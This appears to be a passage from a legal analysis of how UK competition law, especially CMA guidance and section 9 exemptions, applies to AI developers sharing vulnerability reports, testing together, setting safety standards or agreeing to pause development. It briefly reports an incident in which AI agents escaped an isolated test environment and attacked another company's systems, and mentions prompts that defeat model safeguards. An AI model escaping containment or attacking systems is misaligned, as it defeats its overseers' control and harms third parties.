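If a firm is sued, showing the judge its favourable answer probably wouldn't help much on the main question of whether it broke the law. English civil courts decide that question for themselves and generally treat another body's opinion on it as irrelevant. The Tribunal has more flexible rules of evidence, but it would know that the CMA had not checked the facts. Facts that the CMA finds in a formal investigation can bind the parties in later litigation, but informal guidance contains no such findings.

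The firms' request may be more useful to them than the CMA's answer. Their explanation of why they needed each restriction, supported with figures, will be more convincing if they gave it in the request than if they first give it after being sued. The CMA's reply would also help to show that they acted openly.

Claimants can use the same documents, though. Clifford Chance warned that publishing what the parties had disclosed would increase the risk of litigation. A farmer or funder who wanted to sue over 3Keel's guide prices, for example, could start with the CMA's published explanation of how such prices might weaken competition. That would save the claimant's lawyer some work, but the explanation does not mean that 3Keel did anything unlawful.

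### Authorities and claimants abroad

The CMA can make promises only about its own actions. Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on WWF-UK's proposal for grocery retailers* warns that the CMA's protection does not stop regulators in other countries from imposing fines if the agreement harms competition there.

Other authorities' fines can be much larger than the CMA's. Between 2002 and 2017, competing car makers agreed not to advertise that their vehicles were more recyclable than the legal minimum of 85%. Clayton Utz's *Hitting the brakes* reports that the CMA fined the companies more than 160 million Australian dollars, while the European Commission imposed over 806 million for equivalent breaches in the EU. The conduct ended years before the open-door policy began, so the CMA had made them no promises. Even if it had waived its fines, the companies would still have faced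 the Commission's.

Foreign customers can also sue under their own law. In the United States, a successful claimant can normally recover three times its loss. The CMA publishes its open-door answers, so foreign authorities and claimants can read them. A firm with customers in several countries therefore needs advice in each country, preferably before the CMA publishes its answer.

### Three bread makers that widen their data exchange

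Suppose three large bread makers, too big to qualify for the immunity given to small agreements, want to share electric lorries. They tell the CMA that an independent dispatcher will plan the routes and that none of them will see the others' orders. In March the CMA replies that it does not expect to take enforcement action and promises not to fine them. The lorries start running in April.

Many lorries turn out to be half empty. In October the firms decide to plan the routes themselves, so each firm's sales manager can see how much bread every supermarket has ordered from the other two for the following week. The firms don't tell the CMA. The next spring, a supermarket complains that the bread makers have stopped offering it competitive prices.

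| Who objects | April to September, under the original plan | From October, with orders shared |
|---|---|---|
| The CMA | It has promised no fines, though it could still investigate | It can investigate and fine the firms for sharing orders |
| The supermarket | It can sue, but must prove that sharing lorries broke the law | It can sue, and has a much stronger case |
| An authority or customer in Ireland, where the firms also sell bread | The CMA's answer gives no protection | The CMA's answer gives no protection |

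The bread makers keep their protection from fines for the first six months. After that, they could argue that the lorries are still an environmental project that the CMA has reviewed. This might protect the lorries, but not the sharing of orders. The bread makers had told the CMA that nobody would share orders, and it gave its promise on that understanding, so they could hardly claim a legitimate expectation that covered sharing them. In its letter to Fairtrade, the CMA told the parties that if they changed the scope or terms of their plan, they would have to consider whether they could still rely on its guidance.

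They could lose the promise's protection even for the first six months. If an email from February showed that they had always meant to share orders once the lorries were running, the CMA could say that they had withheld important information, and the promise would then not have protected them at any point.

The supermarket could sue for its losses whether or not the CMA imposed a fine. If the exchange of orders raised the price by 2p a loaf and the supermarket bought 50 million loaves, it could claim £1 million. If the bread makers had received a short-form opinion or private advice instead of an open-door answer, they would have had no promise about fines for any of the period.

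The bread makers should have kept the independent dispatcher or gone back to the CMA before October. Asking again might have taken most of a year, and they would have had to keep running half-empty lorries while they waited. WWF-UK, for example, made its request on 29 March 2023 and got a reply dated 19 March 2024, after two formal requests for information and three calls.

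## Which joint AI safety work raises a competition question

As of December 2026, there is no known CMA statement on safety cooperation between AI developers. The CMA's March 2026 blog post, *AI and collusion*, is about software that could help rivals keep prices high. Developers therefore have to work from CMA184, the general guidance on horizontal agreements that the CMA issued in August 2023.

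Developers can warn each other about vulnerabilities and incidents, research or test models together, adopt common safety standards, or agree to slow development. A warning about a vulnerability will rarely raise a competition concern if developers are careful about what else they disclose. An agreement to slow development could be a restriction by object, however good the reasons for it.

### Why a safety purpose is not enough

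The CMA's 2025 decision about car makers is a useful comparison. The companies had legitimate reasons to discuss recycling, because EU directives set minimum standards for it, but they agreed not to advertise recyclability above 85%. According to the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case*, they wanted to "avoid a competitive race". Some manufacturers challenged others that broke the agreement, and their European trade association also intervened.

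The CMA found that the advertising agreement was a restriction of competition by object, although it did not fix car prices or stop anyone from building a car that was 95% recyclable. The CMA did not decide whether the agreement had affected customers, but it pointed out that buyers could not fully compare the cars and that companies might have less reason to invest in greener ones. About £62 million of the £77.7 million in fines was for this agreement. The rest was for a separate agreement not to pay the firms that recycled scrap cars.

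The CMA's decision, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), records that the companies it fined had admitted the infringements and given up their right to appeal, so no court has tested the CMA's reasoning.

AI developers could make a similar mistake for better reasons. Suppose two of them run the same safety test on their models and agree to announce only that both passed, to discourage boasting about small differences. A hospital choosing between the models could not see that one made half as many dangerous mistakes as the other. The developer of the safer model would also gain less from having built it. The CMA told 3Keel, about environmental work, that companies can compete on more than price.

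The CMA does not have to prove that firms meant to restrict competition, although it can take their intentions into account. Its guidance cites a 1983 case about washing machines and dishwashers in Belgium. Manufacturers and official importers had agreed with water suppliers on a label for approved machines, partly to protect drinking water. Other traders could not get the label, which made it harder for them to import the same machines. The Court of Justice held that the agreement had the object of restricting competition even though it also served public health.

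Official encouragement does not make an agreement lawful. The prohibition does not apply to conduct that UK law requires, but a minister's praise for a joint safety plan is not a legal requirement.

The CMA may be able to investigate developers based abroad. In the recycling case, the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen challenged its formal demands for information. According to the CMA's case page, the Court of Appeal ruled in the CMA's favour in January 2024. BMW appealed to the Supreme Court but withdrew as part of a settlement, in which the CMA cancelled BMW's penalty for not complying.

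### Sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A vulnerability might be a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards. If the same prompt works on a rival's model, a warning lets both companies fix the fault without revealing anything about their prices.

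An incident report can contain more sensitive material. Holland & Knight recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an isolated OpenAI test environment, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Most were running an unreleased research model. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra.

A rival's safety team would want to know how the agents got out so that it could check its own test environment, but it would not need to know how long Astra would be delayed. The rival's sales team could use the length of the delay to decide when to launch a competing model, or whether it could put off a price cut. Once OpenAI had announced a delay publicly, repeating it to a rival would add little, but a private briefing with more detail could still reduce the rival's uncertainty about OpenAI's plans.

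In Part 8 of its guidance, the CMA explains that a firm can infringe competition law without asking for competitively sensitive information. If it knowingly receives such information from a rival, the law presumes that it will take the information into account. The firm can avoid this presumption by making clear that it does not want the information, or by reporting the matter to the authorities. A single exchange may be enough, as in a case about water tanks where the infringement consisted of one exchange at a meeting in July 2012.

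Developers can reduce this risk by using a standard form for warnings. The form could cover the kind of system affected, how the attack works and how to stop it, and leave out customers' names, launch dates and spare computing capacity. An independent trustee could remove anything sensitive before passing on a warning. If someone at a safety meeting starts describing next year's products, the others should object at once, have the objection recorded and leave if the discussion continues.

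The developers must also decide who receives the warnings. The CMA is concerned about shared databases that cover much of a market but exclude some competitors or give them access late. If only the five largest developers learned of a new attack in time to block it, smaller ones would look less safe to customers for reasons they could not control. The CMA suggests that fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory access conditions can help.

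The developers have a good reason not to admit everyone, because a detailed description of an attack could help someone carry it out. They could require members to keep the information secure and to have staff who can act on it. A minimum turnover or a high fee would be harder to justify. The developers could also send non-members the fix without the full description of the attack.

A well-run exchange of this kind would probably not restrict competition. If it did, the developers would have reasonable evidence for an exemption under section 9, since they could count the faults they fixed and measure how much sooner they fixed them. They would still have to show that they needed each kind of information they exchanged.

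### Joint research and testing

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings that August. Each company could find faults that the other had missed, because they had developed their tests separately. The models were already on sale, so the tests probably revealed little about either company's plans.

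Testing a rival's unreleased model is riskier, because the testers learn what it can do and perhaps when it will come out. The CMA accepts in Part 4 of its guidance, on research and development, that joint research may require competitors to exchange sensitive information. The exchange can be lawful as an ancillary restraint if it is necessary for the research. Testers need access to the model, but they usually don't need to know its price or launch date.

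A clean team would help, but AI developers may find one hard to set up because the people best able to test a rival's model may also work on improving their own company's. If a developer cannot spare them from that work for a while, it could use an independent laboratory, which would report the faults to the model's owner and send the other developer only a summary.

Joint research can also reduce competition by replacing two projects with one. Suppose two developers are working on different ways to detect when a model is deceiving its users. If they merge the projects and choose one method, they may abandon the better one. The CMA would not count the money saved as a benefit to consumers unless the joint project was likely to deliver results sooner or had a better chance of success.

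Much joint safety research should avoid these problems. The CMA says that basic research, aimed at new knowledge rather than a particular product, generally does not restrict competition. The same is usually true if each company uses the results independently, unless the project appreciably reduces competition in innovation. Two developers that jointly study how models represent information, publish their findings and keep building their models separately should face little competition risk. If their project did restrict competition, they could rely on section 9 by showing that they had combined different skills and found faults neither would have found alone.

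### The block exemption for research and development

Some research agreements qualify for an automatic exemption, which applies until the end of 2035. It covers joint research and research that one party pays another to do. The definition of research includes experiments and the technical testing of products, so it seems to cover much of the work AI safety teams do. The exemption has a market-share limit, which depends on what the project is meant to produce and whether the parties compete.

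If the result would improve or replace something that at least two of the parties already sell, or could realistically start selling within three years, their combined share of the relevant market must not exceed 25% when they make the agreement. Suppose two developers want to build a better filter for dangerous requests to their chatbots. They meet the limit if they have 15% and 8% of the market, a combined 23%, but not if they have 20% and 10%.

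The parties normally calculate their market shares from the value of the previous year's sales. This works poorly for chatbots that many people use for free. If sales figures are not available, the parties can use other reliable information, including spending on research. They can also use a three-year average if the previous year was unrepresentative, but in a young market the older figures may be even less useful.

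The 25% limit does not apply if the project aims at an entirely new kind of product, or at an objective too broad to tie to one product. Finding a way to control models much more capable than today's might be such an objective. If the parties compete in that research, there must be at least three comparable rival projects, or three independent outsiders able to start one. A university might count as one of those outsiders if it had the staff, money and computing power.

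The exemption therefore suits small groups better than large ones. If two leading developers work together on controlling advanced models, they can probably name three others. If all the leading developers join, as someone worried about safety might want, finding three outsiders with similar resources becomes much harder. If the parties do not compete at all, neither limit applies.

They must also meet several other conditions. Every party must have access to the final results for further research and, with some exceptions, for commercial use. If the parties do not exploit the results jointly, each must also give the others any existing know-how that is essential for using the results. A developer can charge for this, but not so much that the others cannot afford it. Some developers may be unwilling to share valuable technical knowledge about their models on those terms.

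Some terms, known as hardcore restrictions, remove the exemption from the whole agreement. For example, the parties cannot forbid each other from doing independent research in the same field after the project ends. With a few exceptions, they also cannot limit output or sales. If two developers agreed to build a safety test together and release no new models until it was ready, they would probably lose the exemption and have to assess their agreement individually, under section 9 if necessary.

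### Common safety standards and release thresholds

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that developers agree on capability checkpoints. A model that reached a set level of ability, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities by itself at a given success rate, would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could develop it further or release it.

Developers can cooperate on standards without going that far. If they agree on one way to measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions, customers can compare models more easily, and a developer whose model does so in 0.2% of tests can advertise that its model is safer than one with a rate of 1%. If the developers also agree that nobody will release a model with a rate above 0.5%, they limit what each can sell. If they agree not to advertise rates below 0.5%, their agreement is very similar to the car makers' agreement.

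Part 9 of the CMA's guidance covers common standards, and one of its worked examples is a standard that competitors cannot meet. An AI standard could fit that description if it required a test that only the largest companies could run. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer writing about EU law, thinks carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be possible if they do not stop other companies from entering the market or growing.

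An open process would reduce the risk. Smaller developers, customers and independent researchers could comment on a draft, and the developers could publish their evidence for choosing 0.5% instead of, say, 2%. They could also let companies prove that a model is safe in other ways, and leave everyone free to set and advertise a stricter standard. The safest arrangement would be for the developers to agree on the measurement and each decide for itself when to release a model.

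A binding threshold might still qualify for exemption under section 9. A model's users benefit directly if it makes fewer dangerous mistakes, and the developers could compare test results from before and after they adopted the threshold. They would find it hardest to explain why publishing the scores was not enough. Publication might do little to keep dangerous models off the market if customers could not understand the scores, or if the mistakes mainly harmed people who had not chosen the model.

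### Pacing agreements

In a pacing agreement, AI developers agree to slow or delay the development or release of models. Amodei called for such coordination among developers in democratic countries, and the same day the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported his call to slow down. According to Holland & Knight, he suggested developers could limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, and the use of AI to build better AI.

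Some ways of slowing down require no agreement. Amodei also proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. The table shows how the law would probably apply to several possible plans.

| Plan | Likely assessment under the Chapter I prohibition |
|---|---|
| One developer decides by itself to delay a model | The prohibition does not apply, because there is no agreement |
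| Several developers separately admit the same outside evaluator | Probably lawful, unless the evaluator passes one company's plans to another |
| Developers agree to hold back any model that fails a specified safety test | Restricts what they can sell; the outcome depends on the test, the length of the delay and who must comply |
| Developers agree on a maximum amount of computing power for training | Close to an agreement to limit output or technical development |
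| Developers agree to release nothing new for six months | At serious risk of being a restriction by object |

A pause looks much like the limits on output and the paid delays that the CMA treats as restrictions by object. The CMA also warns against using a research agreement to delay products or restrict technical development. A pause could have the same result that an ordinary cartel might want. If two developers that had planned to release new models in March agreed to wait until September, their customers would go without the improvements for six months, and each developer could keep charging for its old model without fear that the other would launch a better one.

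The developers could reply that the context made their agreement different, because they were delaying a possibly dangerous product, had left prices alone and would release the models once they passed a test. This is a serious argument, particularly for a short delay tied to a known fault. If the argument succeeded, the CMA would have to judge the pause by its effects. But if the leading developers had all delayed their best models, the CMA would probably find an appreciable effect on innovation, and the agreement would still need an exemption.

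Holland & Knight, writing about US law, thinks a court would look very differently on developers that jointly invested in safety research but set their own timetables. That is probably true in Britain too, provided they really do set them independently. Calling a pause a research project would not make it lawful, because the CMA would look at the agreement's main purpose.

Checking compliance would cause another problem, because each developer would want to know how much computing power the others were using and what they planned to train next. The CMA considers information about current capacity particularly likely to reveal what a firm will do next. An independent monitor could collect the figures and report only whether each company had kept within the limit. This would protect the information, but an unlawful limit would still be unlawful, and the monitor could be liable too. The CMA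 fined the car makers' European trade association £114,000, for example, for its part in their agreements.

A participant could also report the others. Mercedes-Benz took part in both of the car makers' agreements but paid no fine because it had told the CMA about them. A developer that regretted joining a pause might do the same.

Public statements can also raise a competition question. Executives can ask Parliament for a law that makes every developer slow down. But if one announces that his company will delay its next model provided that two named rivals do the same, and they reply with similar announcements, the three may be reaching an agreement through the press. Under the CMA's guidance, even a genuinely public announcement can be part of a concerted practice. The CMA is particularly wary of statements about future plans that do not bind a company in its dealings with customers.

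### Whether preventing severe harm could justify a pause

The developers would argue that customers are better off waiting for a safer model than suffering a disaster caused by an unsafe one. Suppose a six-month delay costs 20 million British users £10 each in lost benefits, or £200 million in total. If a serious accident would cost those users £20 billion, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an accident by at least one percentage point. If the accident would cost them £200 billion, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is enough.

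The case for a pause gets stronger as the possible harm grows, but it also gets harder to prove. To satisfy section 9, the developers would presumably not have to show that an accident would otherwise have happened, but they would need evidence that waiting probably reduced the risk by enough to outweigh its disadvantages. Too few AI disasters have been recorded to tell whether a six-month delay would reduce the chance of one from 1% to 0.9%.

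There is some evidence that is less direct. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a developer can lose control of its models during testing. Developers could also record how many serious faults they found during earlier delays, and whether outside testers agreed that the fixes worked. This evidence might support a delay of several weeks to fix a particular fault. It would be much weaker support for slowing all development, because nobody would know in advance which faults the extra time would reveal.

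The developers would also have to show that users get enough of the benefit. Businesses that use AI models, and their customers, could count as users, but people with no connection to the models would not, even though a disaster might harm them. The CMA's special rule for climate change agreements does not cover AI.

To show that their agreement was indispensable, the developers would have to explain why each could not slow down alone. Their best argument is that a developer that waits while a rival doesn't will lose customers to that rival, whose dangerous model will still reach the market. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its own work after the July 2026 incident weakens this argument only slightly, because a company that pauses after a public failure may still be unwilling to pause whenever its safety team has doubts.

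If only two developers pause, customers may move to less careful companies and the public may be no safer. A pause by every leading developer is more likely to work, but it may eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question, which section 9 does not allow. The developers could reduce this problem by pausing only work on models above a specified level of capability and continuing to compete on price, service and improvements to existing models.

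An exemption is therefore most plausible for a short delay that applies only to models with a demonstrated dangerous ability and ends when they pass a published test. A general pause would be much harder to defend on current evidence. It could still be a good idea, but its supporters would do better to ask Parliament or ministers to permit or require it than to seek an exemption under section 9.

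### Whether the rules would keep smaller developers out

Critics of pacing also worry that the leading developers would write rules that protect their own position. Suppose that certifying a model costs £5 million. A company with annual sales of £10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on certification, while a start-up with sales of £10 million would spend half. The leading companies might sincerely believe that the certificate was necessary and still benefit if the start-up failed to get one.

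Limits on computing power could increase or reduce competition. If only the largest developers stop building bigger models, their smaller rivals have a chance to catch up, so customers may eventually have more choice. But if every developer has to observe a limit that the leaders adopted after training their most powerful models, the leaders may not have to compete to keep their advantage.

An agreement can affect companies that never signed it. The participants might persuade cloud providers to refuse computing power to developers without a certificate, or persuade large customers not to buy from those developers. The CMA would then have to consider whether the agreement prevented other companies from competing effectively, as well as whether it slowed down the participants. Huijts raises the same concern under EU law and distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination that limits output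 or protects established companies.

The participants could answer some of these objections by letting an independent body set the rules, charging smaller companies less for certification and having the rules expire on a set date unless new evidence supports them. Exempting small companies altogether would be better for competition but could defeat the purpose, because a small company may be able to build a dangerous model. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid that problem, and most start-ups would never have to comply with it.

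## A worked request by AI developers in Britain

In this hypothetical example, three AI developers with staff and customers in Britain (Alder, Birch and Cedar) want to work together on safety and would like the CMA's view first. Together they make 60% of UK sales of general-purpose chatbots, so they cannot rely on having a small market share.

Each company already tests its new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. Under the plan, each would send its results to the other two within ten days, even if it had not yet released the model. All three would also run the same test before releasing any new model in Britain, but each would decide alone how to respond to its result.

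The developers would have to use the CMA's general invitation of August 2025, but they could organise their letter around CMA27, the 2014 guidance on short-form opinions.

### The questions

The CMA would probably not answer a question as broad as "Is this plan lawful?", because it leaves that judgement to the firms. It could more easily comment on particular terms. The developers might ask:

1. Can they exchange results for unreleased models if an independent laboratory first removes the model's name, its planned release date and the computing power used to train it?
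2. Does a promise to run the common test restrict competition if each developer remains free to release its model whatever the result?
3. Would the answer change if they agreed to hold back any model that failed until it passed?
4. Can they send full reports only to companies that meet their security requirements, and give everyone else just the fixes?
5. If the plan does restrict competition, can they count accidents avoided among people who don't use their models as a benefit under section 9?

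The developers should include the third question only if they are seriously considering a pass mark, since CMA27 ruled out purely hypothetical agreements. The fifth question matters most for dangerous capabilities, because an attack on a water company would harm its customers even if they had never used a chatbot.

The letter should also explain why the developers need to exchange results with each other. The CMA would probably ask why it is not enough for each developer to send its own results to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models.

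### The plan against each entry condition

The conditions in CMA27 no longer bind anyone, but they are a reasonable guide to which parts of the request the CMA would find difficult.

| Condition | How the plan compares |
|---|---|
| The agreement lies in the future | Met only if the developers have not started exchanging results |
| The parties seriously intend it | Met if they have a draft agreement and a budget |
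| It raises a novel or unresolved question | Easy to argue, especially for questions 3 and 5 |
| An answer would help a wider audience | Easy to argue |
| No EU body or national authority is already dealing with the question | Probably met, though this condition is out of date |
| It has a material link to the United Kingdom | Met, through British customers and the test before release in Britain |
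| The parties will discuss it and sign a joint statement of facts | Met, if outside lawyers keep each company's figures apart |
| The parties accept publication | Difficult |
| The CMA gives it priority | Uncertain |

The developers could argue that their request is novel because the CMA has published no view on safety cooperation between AI developers, and its general guidance leaves open how to value protection from a disaster that has never happened. The CMA might reply that it has already answered the first question, since removing launch dates from an exchange between competitors is standard advice. The developers would do better to concede that point and focus on the other questions.

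The wider audience includes smaller developers, who would want to know whether they could join, and independent laboratories, which would want to know what they could pass on. A favourable answer to the fifth question could also interest companies outside AI whose products endanger bystanders.

Real developers would have more trouble with the first condition. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September 2026 that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Under CMA27, the three companies could not have obtained an opinion on that work, however novel, because it had already begun. They could have asked about a separate future agreement, such as a common test, if they could describe it without relying on their existing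 work.

Alder, Birch and Cedar should therefore wait before exchanging even a trial set of results. But if Alder discovers in the meantime that a simple prompt defeats everyone's safeguards, it should warn the others at once, since a narrow technical warning would rarely raise a competition concern. The developers could say in their letter that they will continue to send such urgent warnings and are asking only about the regular exchange.

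### Publication and secrecy

A short-form opinion came with a published version of the joint statement of facts. For dangerous-capability tests, a careless version could tell an attacker which safeguards fail. The developers could reasonably ask the CMA to remove:

- the test questions, and any method of getting past a safeguard
- the scores of individual models, and the names of unreleased ones
- release dates, training plans and computing capacity
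- details of where and how the laboratory stores the results

They would have to justify each deletion to the CMA, but they have a good legal argument for removing the security details. Before the CMA discloses anything, section 244 of the Enterprise Act 2002 requires it to consider the need to withhold information whose disclosure would be against the public interest. That could cover a method of defeating a safeguard, even if publishing it would not reduce the developer's sales.

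The developers could not expect to hide that the exchange exists, what kinds of results it covers, who receives them or what happens when a model fails. Nobody else could learn from the authority's answer without those facts.

The developers do not need to share some secrets with the CMA. Whether Birch's model explained how to grow a particular virus matters a great deal for safety, but the CMA can decide whether the exchange would help Alder predict Birch's next launch without knowing it. A blank report form and an invented example would probably be enough.

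Proving the plan's benefits without revealing secrets is harder, because the most persuasive evidence may also be the most dangerous to publish. The developers could publish totals instead. If an independent laboratory had found 40 serious faults in a year, 12 of which affected more than one company's model, the published statement could give both numbers without describing any fault. CMA officials could read a few full reports at the laboratory and take no copies. An attacker would still learn from the totals that a method that works on one model is worth trying on the others, though most attackers would presumably try that anyway.

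Developers currently disclose less than this. Felstead found very few public details of how members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, share information with each other. Some of that secrecy may be necessary and some may be habit, and a request to the CMA would at least make the developers decide which details they need to withhold.

### How long the developers would wait

Anthropic published its safety report for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after that, on 22 September, according to Reuters. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP.

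If Alder, Birch and Cedar had submitted a formal request under the old procedure on 9 June, the CMA's target of two to three months would have meant an answer between 9 August and 9 September. The earlier date is three weeks before Fable 5.1 came out, and the later one is six days after Astra did. These dates don't allow for the discussions before the formal request, which had no time limit.

Other precedents give very different dates. The developers would have had their answer on 13 July if the CMA had matched the 34 days that the OFT spent on rural broadband, or at the end of May 2027 if it had taken as long as it did to answer WWF-UK.

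A slow answer would still be useful if the plan did not depend on particular models. The developers could describe the kinds of tests, the form of the reports and a procedure for adding new tests, so that they would not have to return to the CMA every time one of them released a model. But they could not describe a danger nobody had yet thought of. If a later test required much more detail about how a rival trains its models, they would have to consider whether the CMA's earlier answer covered it.

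The CMA can respond quickly to an AI product when it has prepared. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain on 24 November 2026, and the CMA (2026) published a statement the same day on how consumer law applied to it. The CMA had already issued guidance on AI agents and had been working with three other regulators to prepare for such launches. Reminding a company of existing guidance is much easier than assessing a new agreement between competitors, but similar preparation would probably shorten the wait for the three developers.

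### The same request for a pacing agreement

Suppose the three developers also want to agree not to train any model above a certain size for six months. The link to Britain and the wider interest would be just as clear. The developers could argue that the question is unresolved because no British authority has considered such an agreement, but the CMA might reply that its guidance on limiting output already covers it.

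The developers would have to be particularly careful about describing the agreement as a future one. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four subscribers sued the four companies in California on 18 September 2026, alleging that they had agreed to slow down, largely through public statements on 12 September, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. If such claimants obtained a joint letter to the CMA about a planned pause, they would have a signed account of what the companies had discussed.

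The developers could publish the limit without publishing any dangerous test result. They would find it harder to conceal their training plans, because the CMA would need to know whether the limit stopped any of them from training a model they had planned. The agreement would achieve little if none of them had meant to train such a large model in those six months, and it would remove competition between them if all of them had.

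The CMA is less likely to give a favourable answer on the pause, mainly because it could not fix the plan with a small change. If it objected to part of the exchange of test results, it could ask the developers to remove release dates or use a different laboratory, and the exchange would still work. A pause would be pointless without the delay, so the CMA would have to accept or reject the restriction itself.

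The authority would also have to rely on the developers' own account of the benefits. If they stated that six months would halve the risk of a serious accident, its opinion would be only as reliable as that claim. An authority that cared about its reputation would probably refuse the request or attach so many conditions to its answer that it helped nobody.

### A department, a neutral body or the AI Security Institute

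A government department, such as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, could ask on the developers' behalf, as CMA27 allowed. It could show that the question mattered to the public as well as to three companies, which might persuade the CMA to prioritise it. It could also describe a model agreement without revealing which company's unreleased product had failed a particular test. But the department would still need willing companies, and they could not treat the CMA's answer to the department as a promise to them.

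The developers could make a favourable answer to the first question more likely by appointing a neutral body to handle their data, but using an intermediary does not by itself make an exchange safe. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that in February 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into suspected information-sharing between large hotel chains through a shared data provider. The investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, but it suggests that the CMA will look at what information an intermediary shares as well as who runs it.

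If the laboratory told Alder only that a certain kind of attack worked on "another developer's model", Alder could fix the fault and learn little else. But because Alder, Birch and Cedar are the only members, Alder might guess whose model it was from the report's style or date. The laboratory could send out less urgent reports together once a month.

The AI Security Institute could advise the CMA on whether a test measures a real danger, which competition officials are poorly placed to judge. It could also write and publish the common test. Each developer could then adopt the test separately, which would be legally safer than three competitors negotiating its contents.

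Involving the Institute could also weaken part of the developers' case. The exemption requires a direct exchange between the companies to be indispensable, and it might not be if the Institute could collect each company's results and send out warnings quickly. The developers would need to show what the Institute could not do. It might have too few staff, for example, or the developers' own engineers might be able to find the cause of a fault sooner.

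None of these arrangements by itself makes an agreement lawful. The prohibition applies to what the companies agree, and officials attending the meetings have no power to waive it. If Alder announced its release date at a meeting chaired by the Institute, Birch and Cedar would still have learned it. In practice, the officials' presence might discourage such remarks, and their minutes might help prove that nobody made any.

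Even if Parliament required every developer to pass a certain test before release, the three companies could still break the prohibition by agreeing to wait another three months after passing.

### An open-door policy for AI safety

The CMA set up its open-door policy for environmental agreements without new legislation, and it could do the same for AI safety. A useful policy would cover technical warnings, joint testing and common ways of measuring danger, and exclude agreements to limit training or delay releases. Developers would then know which plans were worth submitting, and it would be clear that the CMA was not offering to approve a pause.

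A similar policy for AI safety work would need some features that the environmental policy lacks. The CMA could aim to give a first view within, say, 30 working days. It could accept a technical annex that it would never publish, and delay publishing the rest until the developers had fixed any fault that the answer might help someone find. It should also promise not to fine developers who gave it full information, on much the same conditions as for environmental agreements.

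The guidance that would go with such a policy has a precedent. In 2014 two US agencies explained that competitors could generally share information about cyber threats if the sharing was properly designed. An article on Mondaq calls their statement a useful model for AI because it distinguished technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it, from prices, output, costs, customers and strategic plans. The article adds that the statement does not necessarily help with agreements on release dates or the pace of development.

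A reasonable objection is that very few companies would use the policy. Only a handful build the most capable models, so the CMA might write a long document and receive one request, as nearly happened to the OFT. Smaller developers and testing laboratories might also ask, but they could manage with a few worked examples in ordinary guidance. Examples would cost the CMA less, and a company could use them without telling anyone its plans.

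The CMA could sensibly publish the examples first and offer individual answers only for plans the examples don't cover. For Alder, Birch and Cedar, an example about exchanging anonymised test results might settle the first two questions in an afternoon. The companies would still need to ask about a pass mark and about benefits to people who don't use their models. They could also still face private claims, however good the CMA's policy was.

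### What legislation could do

A block exemption order would protect the developers more than advice can, because customers could not win damages under the Chapter I prohibition over an agreement that met the order's conditions. An order for AI safety might cover exchanges of technical findings through a neutral body, provided that nobody shared prices or release dates.

Such an order would take time. The CMA began its review of the exemption for technology licences on 26 July 2024, and the new order came into force on 1 May 2026, just over 21 months later, according to ABC Money's *CMA issues final guidance on technology licensing deals* (2026). That order was fairly uncontroversial because it largely kept an existing exemption, and the consultation on the CMA's proposal drew only 12 responses, most of which favoured replacing the old rules. An order for AI safety would have no earlier version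 to copy, though ministers might act faster if they thought the matter urgent.

The licensing order also lets the CMA demand information from a company that claims the exemption, and cancel the exemption for a particular agreement by written notice. Companies that exceed the market-share limit keep their protection for three more calendar years after the year in which they exceed it. A similar rule would suit AI developers, whose market shares can change before they have time to redraft an agreement.

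A block exemption could not easily cover a general pause. The CMA can recommend one only for a category of agreements likely to meet the section 9 conditions, and it would have the same doubts about whether a pause meets them when considering an order as when writing a letter.

Paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 to the Competition Act gives ministers a broader power. The Secretary of State can exclude an agreement, or a category of agreements, from the Chapter I prohibition if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The agreement does not have to meet the section 9 conditions, so ministers could take into account protection for people who never use the product. They can also provide that the prohibition never applied to the agreement, which the CMA could not do by letter.

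This would be the closest British equivalent to the "narrow waiver" for safety conversations that Amodei requested from the US government, and it could also permit a pause. Ministers could limit the exclusion to six months, require the developers to report to the AI Security Institute, and leave prices and customer contracts subject to competition law. They would have to defend the decision publicly, which seems right if the leading developers are going to withhold products from millions of people to protect the public. An exclusion from the Chapter I prohibition would not by itself lift the separate ban on abusing a dominant position.

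Most such agreements would also have to be lawful in the United States and the European Union, so British legislation would settle only part of the problem. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety cooperation, while Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. The same month, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), but the EU's antitrust chief said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Perlman's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (2026).
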